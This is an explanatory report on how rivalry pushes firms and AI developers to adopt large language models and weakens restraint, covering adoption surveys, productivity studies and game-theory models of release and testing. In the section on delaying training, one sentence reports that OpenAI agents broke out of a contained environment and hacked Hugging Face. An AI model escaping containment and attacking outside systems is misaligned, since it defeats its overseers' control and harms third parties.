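# Competitive advantage from large language models and the case for holding back

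## Who competes, for what, and what holding back means

A large language model (LLM) is a computer system that a company trains on large amounts of text to write, answer questions and produce code. Many LLMs now also work as agents, using software tools to search files, run programs or send messages, often without a person approving each step. Businesses and public bodies use LLMs to get more done for the same money, and partly because they expect their rivals to use them too.

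Because of this rivalry, an organisation that waits, tests for longer or keeps a person checking the output is at an immediate disadvantage, and it may lose customers to a competitor that does none of these things. The strength of this pressure depends on who is competing and what they would give up by holding back.

### Adopters, developers and governments

Adopters are firms and public bodies that use an LLM in their own work, such as a law office that drafts contracts with one or a town hall that answers letters with one. Mostly they want time. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 American small-business owners in August 2026, and 74% of those who used AI named efficiency and time savings as a major benefit, as The Tribune reported in *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). (All of them had gone through a Goldman Sachs business programme, so they are probably keener than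 the average shopkeeper.)

Developers train LLMs and sell access to them or release them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are the best-known American developers, and they compete to have the best frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models at the time. They want paying customers, who switch between providers. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), the share of businesses paying OpenAI rose through most of 2025 and then levelled off, while Anthropic's share grew sharply in early 2026 and became the largest in the data. Developers also want investors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a September 2026 interview with its fellow Connor Martin, describes OpenAI and Anthropic as preparing stock-market listings at valuations above a trillion dollars.

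Governments hope for growth at home and strength abroad. Mathias Cormann, head of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, wants AI to spread to firms of every size to improve "productivity and competitiveness", as WAM reported in *AI adoption accelerates across OECD; major gaps persist among businesses and generations* (2026). Donald Trump was blunter about strength abroad, saying at the UN in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence, wins", according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*.

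Governments also use LLMs, and they write the rules for everybody else. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the "evidence dilemma" they face in writing those rules. If they act early, they may lock in rules that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm.

### How many firms use LLMs

About a quarter of American businesses with employees were using some kind of AI by the end of October 2026. The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample every two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives 25.0% for the period ending 1 November, up from 17.3% in mid-November 2025. The two figures are not quite comparable because in October the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence", the name Trump had ordered federal agencies to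 use for AI. In the first round with the new wording, the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, though nobody has shown that the wording caused the increase.

Big firms are well ahead of small ones. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) averaged six rounds of the survey up to early October and found 40.7% for firms with 250 or more employees and 23.3% for firms with one to four.

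Other counts are much higher. Ramp, a corporate spending platform, found that 55.9% of the businesses in its sample paid for an AI product in September 2026. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, warns against averaging such figures, because Ramp's sample includes only its own customers and paying for a product does not prove that anyone uses it.

The Census question also covers forecasting software and image recognition. The best figure for LLMs alone is a little older. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, and found that 69% of firms used AI in some form. NBER's summary of the study, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), reports that 41% used LLMs to generate text.

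Much of this use is limited. The same executives averaged about an hour and a half a week with AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* analyses a Census supplement from the same winter, in which 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions.

### The vocabulary, with two bakeries

Two bakeries on the same street are enough to explain most of the terms.

An efficiency gain is more output from the same labour and capital, or the same output from less. For example, a bakery buys a mixing machine, and its four bakers now make 300 loaves in a morning instead of 200.

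A competitive advantage is a lower cost or a better product than rivals have, and it earns higher profit only while they cannot match it. If one bakery has a kneading machine and the bakery across the street kneads by hand, the first can charge less or keep the savings as profit. Once the second gets the machine too, both are still more efficient than before, but the first has lost its advantage. With LLMs this can happen quickly, since rivals can often rent the same model from the same developer.

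First-mover advantage is the extra market share or profit that goes to whoever deploys first. Suppose one bakery opens a stall at a new railway station a year before its rival. By the time the rival opens, some commuters will have a habit of buying from the first stall, and they will stay even if the rival's bread is just as good. The size of this effect varies a lot, and sometimes the latecomer does better by learning from the first mover's mistakes.

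A safety measure is anything that makes harm less likely or less severe in exchange for some money, time or performance. For example, a guard that stops a mixer whenever someone lifts the lid prevents hand injuries but slows the work slightly. For LLMs, the usual safety measures are testing, human review and limits on who gets access.

Shared harm, which economists call an externality, is damage from one actor's choice that falls partly on others, so the actor does not count all of it. Suppose there are two bakeries on a street and one poisons a dozen customers. Frightened neighbours may avoid both shops for months. When the careless baker decides how often to clean his fridge, he considers a fine and his own lost sales but not the other bakery's, so he cleans less often than would be best for the street as a whole.

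Restraint is a choice to delay, limit or forgo something the actor could do. For example, a baker shows restraint by throwing away yesterday's cream cakes when he could still sell them.

That last point matters for reading the surveys. In late October, 61.9% of American employer businesses said they were not using AI, but not all of them should be counted as cautious, because a firm that cannot afford a tool or has no use for it is not holding back. Among smaller firms across the OECD, according to WAM, the obstacles are mostly finance, digital infrastructure and skills.

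Restraint and safety measures overlap but are not the same. A developer that delays a model for a month and tests it has done both. If nobody tests anything during that month, the delay may add very little safety.

### Four ways of holding back

The simplest form of restraint is not using a model for a particular task. A firm might write its advertisements with an LLM but not use one to sort job applications. The firm bears most of the cost, because it pays people for work that a rival gets done more cheaply, though its customers may face higher prices or longer waits. Most of the benefit goes to the applicants, who avoid bad automated decisions without knowing it.

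Some evidence suggests that firms do draw such lines. In a Eurobarometer survey of small and mid-sized European companies, almost half did not trust AI or automated systems with decisions about staff, as dpa-AFX reported in *EU Survey Highlights Growing Use Of AI In European Companies* (2026). But a firm that distrusts AI may still use it. Holding back also does not always leave a firm worse off. In PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, 23% of small firms say they have gained customers who specifically want a person doing the work.

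A firm can also use the model and keep human review, for example by having an employee read each reply the LLM drafts before it goes out. The firm then gives up part of the efficiency gain, because it pays the reviewer and both the firm and the customer wait for the review. This seems to be the normal arrangement in Europe for now, since most companies in the Eurobarometer survey said that people make the decisions and only 2% described theirs as fully automated. The survey also counted scheduling and monitoring software that contains no AI, so the figure is only a rough guide to LLMs. A firm that requires review on paper can still do little of it in practice. About 74% of the AI-using owners in the Goldman Sachs survey had no formal policy on how employees may use the technology, which leaves the checking to each employee's habits.

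Developers instead choose when and how to release a finished model. They can hold it back for more testing, open it only to selected customers, or block some of its functions. A developer that does so loses sales and perhaps its place in the market, which can shift within months. Would-be users lose as well. A security company, for example, may have a good reason to want functions that a developer blocks for fear of criminals. Bengio and colleagues describe a mild case from 2025, when several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The developers still released those models, so they gave up much less than they would have with a long delay.

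The most drastic form of holding back is delaying training, where the developer puts off building the next model or stops partway through. Expensive computers may stand idle, and every product that would have followed arrives later. This hurts investors and anyone who would have benefited from the better model sooner. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, Martin cites a projection that AI capital spending will reach as much as 2.5% of American GDP in 2027, and he argues that any decision by the big developers that hurts their business would probably affect the whole economy.

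Delaying a model's training, unlike delaying its release, can prevent harm that arises inside the developer before any customer has the model. In the summer of 2026, for example, a swarm of OpenAI's own agents broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The risk of such accidents explains the interest in pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for pacing that September. Martin contrasts it with an indefinite pause, which he thinks is impractical because people in the industry assume that somebody will build the technology sooner or later.

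Governments can impose any of these forms of restraint by law. Firms covered by the law then bear a burden that competitors in other countries escape.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Suppose two developers have each finished a model and must decide whether to spend three more months testing it. If both test, neither falls behind and the models do less damage. If only one tests, it loses customers to the other.

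This is a prisoner's dilemma if each developer does better by releasing now, whatever the other does. A developer that waits loses customers if its rival releases, while releasing first wins the rival's customers. That gain outweighs the developer's share of the extra harm, because most of the harm falls on other people. So both release, and both end up worse off than if they had waited, because each also suffers from the damage the other causes, for example through public distrust. The name comes from a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each gets a lighter sentence by testifying against the other, whether or not the other talks, so both testify and serve longer than if both had kept quiet.

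Suppose instead that each developer would rather wait if it knew for certain that its rival was waiting, because it fears an accident more than it wants the extra customers. It would still release if its rival did, since the danger would then exist anyway and waiting would also lose it business. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It has two stable outcomes, both developers waiting or both releasing, and which one occurs depends on what each expects the other to do. Even though both would prefer that neither released, doubt about the other's plans can be enough to make them release.

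The two situations call for different remedies. In an assurance game, trust and verification are enough: if inspectors can confirm that the rival is really testing, each side has its own reason to carry on testing. In a prisoner's dilemma the same inspectors achieve nothing by themselves, because a developer that learns its rival is waiting has learned that the coast is clear. Something has to change the payoffs, such as a fine for early release, liability for the damage, or customers who pay more for a tested model. (Inspectors become useful again at that point, since nobody can fine a breach that they cannot detect.)

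The game rivals are in depends partly on what they believe. If the people running a developer think a badly controlled model could ruin them along with everyone else, waiting looks attractive as long as others wait. If they expect modest harm that mostly affects strangers, their situation is closer to a prisoner's dilemma. Likewise, a government that believes the winner takes everything will see a rival's restraint as a chance to get ahead. Plenty of competition between adopters fits neither game. Where an LLM does a job well and harms nobody, two firms that both use it are just competing, and there is no reason for either to hold back.

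People often confuse the prisoner's dilemma with the assurance game. Martin says that the developers appear to see a slowdown as "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", in which neither wants to slow down alone without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. Read literally, that is an assurance game, because the assurance would not help in a true prisoner's dilemma. But he also describes pressure from the stock market against any slowdown, which a rival's promise does not remove, so his account contains elements of both games.

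The companies' own statements can't establish whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. A developer in an assurance game would hold back if its rival did. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma has good reason to claim the same, because it gains when its rival holds back. A developer's behavior after it sees that its rival has stopped would be better evidence.

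## How large the efficiency gains are, from single tasks to whole firms

The more LLMs save a firm, the more it loses by holding back. The measured savings vary enormously with what researchers look at. Some programmers now write many times as much code as they used to, while about nine in ten executives say AI has not changed productivity at their company. Both can be true because much of the time an LLM saves on one task is lost before it affects the company's financial results.

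### Single tasks

The simplest way to measure a gain is to compare people who have an LLM with people who do the same work without one. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas's review of the evidence up to March 2026, describes the best-known early studies. In these, professionals with ChatGPT wrote press releases and similar texts faster and better, and customer-support agents with an AI assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour.

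Later experiments mostly had similar results. Cruces and colleagues asked 1,174 Argentine adults to solve a business problem, some of them with an assistant built on GPT-4.1. According to Imas, the assistant raised scores for everyone but helped less-educated people most, closing about three quarters of the gap between them and the better educated. Most of the gap came back in a later exercise without the assistant, so people had relied on the assistant more than they had learned from it.

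Not all studies show time savings. In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks in software they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The group was small and the tools are now old, so the result is weak evidence of how fast programmers work with today's agents. The more lasting finding is that the programmers misjudged their own speed. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. Workers' own estimates of the time they save may therefore be unreliable.

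### Programmers over months

Experiments like these use short, well-defined tasks, but a firm needs to know whether the gain persists in ordinary work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 programmers at a mid-sized business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer gave them a year to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for review before it is added to the product.

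They reached that point in the tenth month. The average active programmer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

AI did not cause all of that, since other things at the company changed too. To isolate its effect, the researchers measured how each programmer's output changed after they adopted the tools, and compared this with the change for colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Only about 12% came when a programmer first started using AI, and the rest built up over months of use.

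Even the 1.46 is uncertain, although it is much clearer that the effect is positive. Programmers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and productive programmers accumulate AI-written code faster than slow ones. Two stricter methods put the average gain at only 14% and 18%, and the 18% was not statistically significant. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use, because they attribute the steep rise of early 2026 to the time period rather than to the tools.

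People do not seem to have gamed the public target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, though it gave them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

This company had no limit on tool budgets and plenty of new code, which made it close to an ideal customer for AI, so the researchers treat their estimates as an upper bound. Output rose by 44% in codebases started since 2022. In older ones it rose by 12%, too little to distinguish from no change, which fits METR's finding of a slowdown among people working on mature software. Monthly spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI tool, rose from $42 per programmer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

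### From written code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied how much of the extra code programmers write with AI tools ends up in software that somebody can use. They had data on more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a platform where people store and share code. They matched each programmer who took up an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next.

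One study measured how three generations of AI coding tools affected the number of commits (saved sets of changes) programmers made. Autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that edit files while the programmer watches brought the increase to 140%, and adding the newest agents, which take a whole task and work on it alone, brought it to 180%.

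The gain shrank at nearly every step towards a finished product. Programmers who had adopted all three kinds of tool wrote about 17 times as many lines of code as before, but made 2.8 times as many commits and 2.5 times as many pull requests. They worked on 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases, which are packaged versions for people to install.

Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not grown in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data cannot separate these explanations.

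The 30% may understate the benefit. A release may contain more than it used to, which a simple count misses, and the study leaves out software that companies write for their own use. But people often adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, which would exaggerate the gain. The study tried to remove this bias by matching on recent activity, and the same test on coding tools without AI showed no such gain.

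### Why gains shrink on the way up

Efficiency gains shrink from single tasks to whole firms mostly because the tasks that get faster are only part of the work. Suppose a programmer works 40 hours a week and spends 30% of them, or 12 hours, writing code. If an LLM doubles her coding speed, the coding takes 6 hours and the week's work takes 34, a 15% reduction. If she fills the free hours with more of the same mix of work, her output rises by about 18%, because 40 divided by 34 is 1.18.

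That is far short of double, and better models help less than one might expect. Even if the LLM wrote all her code instantly, her output could rise by at most 43%, because she would still have 28 hours of meetings, planning and checking that the LLM does not speed up.

New work can also reduce the gain. If she spends 3 more hours a week checking the faster-written code, the same week's work takes 37 hours instead of 34, and the gain in output drops from 18% to 8%.

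Demirer and colleagues put this idea into a formula. At each stage of making software, people combine what arrives from the stage before with their own effort. If the incoming material grows by a factor $A$ and human effort stays the same, the stage's output grows by a factor of

$$\left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the weight of the incoming material in the stage's output, and $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more material can make up for less human effort. If $\sigma$ were high, a large increase in code could compensate for a shortage of reviewers. The GitHub data fit a low $\sigma$ of 0.25, which makes $\rho$ equal to −3.

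If $\theta$ is one half at some stage, to pick a number for illustration, doubling the amount of code raises that stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by 26%. Adding a second stage of the same kind would reduce the 21% gain to about 9%. The formula somewhat understates the gain because it holds human effort at each stage fixed. In practice, a programmer who writes less code can use the time saved for review.

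Review was the bottleneck at the company in the previous study. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The company coped mainly by using AI tools for review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which human reviewers left written comments also fell, from about 39% to 21%.

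Human review is a safety measure, so part of this efficiency gain may have come from giving up some safety. It is hard to tell whether the company lost anything by this. Programmers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to fix a bug soon after an AI-written change. But as He and colleagues point out, these signals miss many defects, as well as outages and code that is hard to maintain. If the company had required a person to read every change, its programmers would probably have gained less. A firm that keeps its reviewers while a rival drops them faces this trade-off between speed and safety, and the faster the LLM writes, the more work is delayed waiting for review.

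Reorganisation also takes time and money before it raises output. A firm has to train people, change who does what and work out which jobs an LLM does badly, and none of this effort counts as output. Measured productivity can therefore fall before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Imas cites a survey by the consultancy BCG in which only 36% of workers felt properly trained to use AI. The software company's programmers needed about nine months with the tools to double their output, which fits the later, rising part of the curve.

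### Whole firms

Programming is also unusually well suited to LLMs, and programmers are a small part of most firms. If they account for a tenth of the payroll, saving 15% of their time saves 1.5% of the firm's labour. Gains for the whole firm should therefore be small unless LLMs help many other employees too.

The best evidence from company accounts comes from the European Union. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) combined the accounts of about 12,000 firms there with survey answers from 2019 to 2024, and found that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4%. Medium-sized and large firms got most of the benefit, and firms gained more if they also invested in training or in software and data.

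Productive firms adopt AI more often, so simply comparing users with non-users would be misleading. The researchers matched each European firm with similar American ones and used the American firms' adoption rate to predict the European firm's. This works only if American adoption is related to a European firm's productivity solely through that firm's own use of AI, which is hard to prove. A bigger problem for this question is that the survey asked about AI and "big data analytics" together, and about two thirds of the study period came before ChatGPT. The 4% figure is therefore weak evidence about LLMs, though it is good evidence about data-driven technology in general.

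The evidence for recent years comes mainly from surveys of executives. In the survey of nearly 6,000 executives that supplied the adoption figures above, Yotzov and colleagues also asked how AI had changed sales per employee at their firms over the past three years. About 89% reported no effect. Yotzov and colleagues wrote "over 80%" in the first version of the paper, so older accounts give a lower figure. The average gain was approximately 0.29%. The average is approximate because executives picked from five broad answers and the researchers gave each a value, such as 2.5% for a small increase.

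These executives were asked in the winter of 2025–26 about the previous three years, and for most of that time LLMs could not do much without constant supervision. Use was also light. In a separate survey by the same researchers, American employees averaged about 1.8 hours a week with AI, not much more than the executives. Even if AI doubled those employees' output during those hours, it would save them less than 5% of a 40-hour week.

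Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, got a more positive answer from nearly 750 American finance chiefs that same winter. On average, the finance chiefs said AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025. But the researchers also asked how much AI had changed revenue and the number of employees, and calculated a much smaller gain from those answers. *AI, productivity, and work*, a June 2026 column by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, puts it at about 0.6%.

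Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects delays, since a better product or a quicker process may take a while to bring in money. That is plausible, but METR's results with programmers suggest another explanation, that people overestimate how much AI helps them. Both may be partly right. The 0.6% is also an estimate, based on what executives attribute to AI rather than on audited accounts.

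A later survey by the consultancy McKinsey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gap. It covered 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Among those who used AI at work, 80% said it had made them more productive, but only 37% of all respondents said AI had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit. That share had not changed in a year, although the share of organisations using AI on a large scale had risen from 38% to 44%. Only about 6% said AI's effect was significant and amounted to at least 5% of profit. The sample leans heavily towards AI users and McKinsey sells advice on AI, so the survey is more likely to overstate the benefit than to understate it.

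Profit can understate gains in efficiency, because they may go to customers through lower prices or to employees through easier workdays, particularly when rivals have the same tools.

Experiments on whole businesses are rare. In one that Imas describes, Otis and colleagues gave an assistant built on GPT-4 to some of 640 small-business owners in Kenya and found no average effect on revenue or profit after five months. Businesses that had been doing well improved by about 15%, while weaker ones did 8% to 10% worse. The model is old now, but the split shows that an average near zero can hide large gains and losses.

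### The national economy

The evidence of gains is even weaker at the level of a whole country. Imas cites a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, who linked surveys on chatbot use to official records for 25,000 workers in 7,000 workplaces. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, they could rule out effects on pay or hours larger than 2%. Output could still have risen, because workers can get more done without earning more or working fewer hours.

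American productivity has been growing quickly. Output per hour rose 2.8% over the latest year, according to figures from the economist Jason Furman that Imas reproduces, and Furman judged that AI was contributing. Imas had earlier thought that AI's effect was not yet visible in the national figures, but after an upward revision in March 2026 he said he saw signs of it.

The surveys suggest that AI's contribution was small. If AI added 0.6% to productivity in 2025, as the finance chiefs' answers imply, it accounted for about a fifth of that growth. The American executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues put the gain at under 0.3% over three years, which would be a few percent of the growth in any one year. These comparisons are rough, because the average firm does not represent the whole economy and neither survey focuses on the companies that build AI, but most of the growth still seems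 to have come from something else.

Forecasts for the coming decade are even further apart. Yotzov and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by at most 0.66% over ten years. They also cite Briggs and Kodnani, who think generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or about 16% over the decade. The two estimates use different measures of productivity, but that explains little of the gap. Both were made before coding agents were widely used.

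### What executives expect and what they spend

Executives expect considerably more from AI than they have had so far.

| Survey | Gain reported so far | Gain expected |
|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues, four countries | 0.29% over three years | 1.4% over the next three years |
| Baslandze and colleagues, executives' direct estimate | 1.8% in 2025 | 3.0% in 2026 |
| Baslandze and colleagues, implied by revenue and employment | about 0.6% in 2025 | about 1.8% in 2026 |

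American firms expect the largest productivity gains in the four-country survey, about 2.3% over three years, compared with 0.9% in Germany. But 60% of all firms expect no effect on productivity over that period. The average gain comes from an optimistic minority, including the 12% of firms that expect a gain of more than 5%.

It is unclear how far to trust these forecasts. The executives in the surveys by Yotzov and colleagues have a good record of predicting their own firm's sales and employment a year ahead, and they know their business better than an outside economist does. But ordinary sales growth is much easier to predict than the effect of a new technology, and the forecasts about AI that can be checked have predicted more change than occurred. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only about half that share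 reported that it had, according to Tinkoff and colleagues. Those forecasts were about jobs, not productivity, but the same optimism about what AI can take over probably affects both kinds of forecast.

Expected gains seem to drive investment more than realised ones. Most respondents to the McKinsey survey said their organisation planned to spend more on AI, even though only 37% saw any effect on profit and about a fifth said running costs were already limiting their use. Baslandze and colleagues likewise found that many small firms with no AI spending in 2025 planned to start in 2026. The role of expected gains is an inference from what firms say and do, and there is a simpler explanation for some of the spending. The median firm in the Baslandze survey planned to spend only $35,000 on AI in 2026, an amount a company can risk on a few subscriptions without being convinced that AI will bring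 gains.

After their results for the first quarter of 2026, the five largest companies building data centres were on course to invest more than $650 billion that year, according to The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* (2026). Spending that much makes sense only if the firms that rent the computing power eventually see much larger gains than they have reported.

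A poor year of results at other firms may therefore do little to ease the pressure on a cautious adopter. Last year's profits are mostly not why its rivals are buying LLMs, so they may well keep buying after a disappointing year, and its own board will ask what happens if the rivals are right.

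## How a cost saving becomes an advantage, and when adoption turns into a trap

An LLM that lowers a firm's costs raises its profit on each sale and lets it expand, partly by taking sales from rivals. A rival that changes nothing can therefore end up earning less than before, so a firm deciding whether to wait has to consider the sales it could lose as well as the savings it would forgo. A small model shows roughly how this works and what else must be true for all the firms to be better off holding back.

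### Two agencies and one tool

Suppose two translation agencies sell the same service. Each decides how much to translate, and the market price falls as their combined output rises. Economists call this a Cournot game. The numbers below are hypothetical.

Let the price be $1 - q_1 - q_2$, where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the two agencies' outputs, and let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be their costs per unit. Agency 1 then earns $q_1(1 - q_1 - q_2 - c_1)$. For any given output of its rival, it earns most by choosing $q_1 = (1 - q_2 - c_1)/2$. Agency 2 reasons the same way, and solving the two equations together gives

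$$q_i = \frac{1 - 2c_i + c_j}{3}, \qquad \text{profit}_i = q_i^2.$$

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a more general version of this standard result that allows for more firms and for products that are only partly alike. In both versions, a firm's profit falls when its own costs rise or a rival's costs fall.

An LLM cuts an agency's unit cost from 0.4 to 0.3. The table gives agency 1's profit first and agency 2's second.

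| | Agency 2 does not adopt | Agency 2 adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **Agency 1 does not adopt** | 0.040, 0.040 | 0.028, 0.071 |
| **Agency 1 adopts** | 0.071, 0.028 | 0.054, 0.054 |

An agency earns more by adopting, whether or not its rival does. Adopting adds 0.031 to its profit if the rival has not adopted and 0.027 if it has. A lone holdout loses about 31% of its profit, even though its costs and the quality of its work have not changed. The adopter's extra output pushes the price down from 0.60 to 0.57, and the holdout sells less at that lower price.

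When both agencies adopt, each earns 0.054, up from 0.040 without the tool, so this is not yet a prisoner's dilemma. Their customers gain too, because the price falls to 0.53, which passes on two thirds of the cost saving.

A 25% cost cut is larger than the gains firms have measured so far. If the LLM cut costs by only 5%, a lone holdout would lose about 7% of its profit. The loss also depends on how closely the firms compete. In Tsoy's version of the formula, with the original 25% cut, a lone holdout loses 11% of its profit instead of 31% if the two products are halfway between unrelated and identical.

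Holding out is much more dangerous when there are more rivals. If six other agencies sell the same service and all of them adopt, the price falls to 0.40, which is the holdout's own cost, so the holdout makes no profit. A tool that raises profits when there are two firms can therefore become necessary for staying in business in a crowded market.

### Adding a shared harm

Now suppose that each agency's use of the LLM also harms both agencies. For example, a few badly translated medicine leaflets might make hospitals wary of every translation agency, including the careful ones. Let each adoption cost each agency an amount $s$.

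If only one agency adopts, it earns $0.071 - s$ and the other earns $0.028 - s$. If both adopt, each earns $0.054 - 2s$. This is a prisoner's dilemma if $s$ is between about 0.007 and 0.027. Below 0.027, each agency earns more by adopting, whatever its rival does, and above 0.007, both earn less when both adopt than when neither does.

For instance, when $s$ is 0.020, two agencies that hold back earn 0.040 each. Either could raise its profit to 0.051 by adopting alone, which would leave the other with 0.008. So both adopt and earn 0.014 each.

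If $s$ is below 0.007, the harm is too small to outweigh the savings, and both agencies gain from adopting. The dilemma arises only when $s$ is between 0.007 and 0.027, where the harm to the two agencies together outweighs their savings, but each one's own share is still smaller than its gain from adopting. Between 0.027 and 0.031, one agency adopts and the other stays out. Above 0.031, each agency's own share of the harm is enough to deter it, and neither adopts.

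The conflict between competition and restraint therefore comes from shared harm, not from efficiency gains alone. An expensive tool can create what looks like a similar conflict. If the LLM did no harm but cost each agency a flat fee of 0.020, both would still buy it and both would end up with 0.034, less than they started with. But customers would gain more from the lower price than the agencies lost. The agencies might like to agree not to buy the tool, but nobody else should want that agreement, because it would be a cartel.

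Even when firms share a harm and are in a prisoner's dilemma, restraint is not necessarily better for everyone. If the harm falls only on the two agencies and $s$ is below about 0.014, customers gain more from the lower price than the agencies lose.

The opposite problem arises when the harm falls entirely on outsiders, such as patients who take the wrong dose because of a bad translation. The agencies' profits are then the same as in the table, so both adopt and are pleased with the result. The conflict is between the agencies and the public. Helping the agencies trust each other would achieve nothing, because neither wants the other to stop.

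### Why the advantage fades

The first agency to adopt soon loses part of its gain. It earns 0.031 more than before while it is alone, but only 0.014 more once its rival has the same tool.

Jay Barney, a management scholar at the University of Utah, and Martin Reeves, who chairs the BCG Henderson Institute, a consultancy's think tank, expect generative AI to follow this pattern. They compare it to the steam engine, the electric motor and the personal computer. These created enormous value, but few gave their users a lasting advantage, because practically every company had to adopt them. Barney and Reeves accept that early movers profit for a while, but they think AI will more often remove an existing advantage than create a new one.

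Barney makes the argument in more detail in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why AI Will Not Provide Sustainable Competitive Advantage*, written with the computer scientist David Wingate and Barclay Burns. They say an advantage lasts only if it is valuable, unique to the company and impossible for others to copy. AI is valuable, but any company can get it. Their main example is start-ups selling cheap digital therapists. Because the start-ups all build on similar models, their products will work about equally well, and the winner will be the one with better business partnerships or more referrals from existing patients.

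Barney gives a simpler example in the University of Utah's *Don't look to AI for a competitive advantage*. If several companies ask a chatbot for seven new toothbrush ideas, they all get roughly the same seven.

Some of the evidence in the article is out of date. Barney and his co-authors wrote when GPT-4 and Gemini were new and described such models as only a few percentage points better than the ones before. Coding tools have since gone from suggesting the next line to taking on whole tasks. But the argument does not depend on slow progress, because even a much better model gives no company an advantage if every competitor can rent it the same day.

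Private data could still give a company an advantage. An insurer with thirty years of claims records can give an LLM examples that a new competitor does not have. Barney and his co-authors answer that models need less and less data, so a company will soon need only a small amount of its own, which it will find easy to obtain. It is plausible that companies will need less data, but the claim that they will easily obtain it is much weaker, because some records exist in only one company, and a competitor that needs only a few of them still has to get them.

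Reorganised work may also be hard to copy. Two law firms can rent the same model, but if only one has changed who drafts, who checks and how it charges clients, only that firm will save much. This fits the European accounts data, in which firms gained more from AI if they also invested in training. Rivals can copy a better way of working by hiring people who know it, but that takes longer than buying a subscription.

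Speed of learning matters for a similar reason. The programmers at the software company described earlier needed about nine months with AI tools to double their output, so a competitor that started a year later might spend most of another year catching up. But a latecomer may learn faster because the tools have improved, and it avoids habits that suited an older model. It is hard to predict which effect will be larger.

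Barney and Reeves allow one exception, which is that AI may amplify an advantage a company already has. The Cournot game shows how. Suppose one agency starts with a cost of 0.3 per unit and the other with 0.4, and the same tool saves each of them 0.1 per unit. The leader's profit rises from 0.071 to 0.090 and the other's from 0.028 to 0.040. The gap between them grows, mainly because the leader saves on more units, although the weaker agency gains more in percentage terms. The split was even sharper in the experiment with small businesses in Kenya, where the strong ones improved with an AI assistant and the weak ones did worse.

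All of this assumes that every company can buy the same model. When a developer opens its best model only to selected customers, those customers have an advantage that others cannot copy until access widens.

The replies show that some companies will keep a lead for years, but in each case the lasting part of the advantage is something the company has other than the LLM, such as records, skills or a larger business.

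### Why a fading advantage still compels adoption

Barney concludes that "all firms will have to respond to AI", even if it gives them no lasting advantage. The advantage disappears because competitors adopt AI too, and that same adoption hurts any company that has not adopted it.

Suppose one translation agency adopts a year before the other. During that year it earns 0.071 and the other earns 0.028. The gap of 0.043 is more than either agency earned in a year before adoption. Once both have adopted, each earns 0.054 a year.

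If an agency's rival is going to adopt anyway, the agency's choice is between 0.054 and 0.028 a year for as long as it stays out. Adopting is clearly better even though it gives no lead, so the agency should not base its decision on how long its advantage will last.

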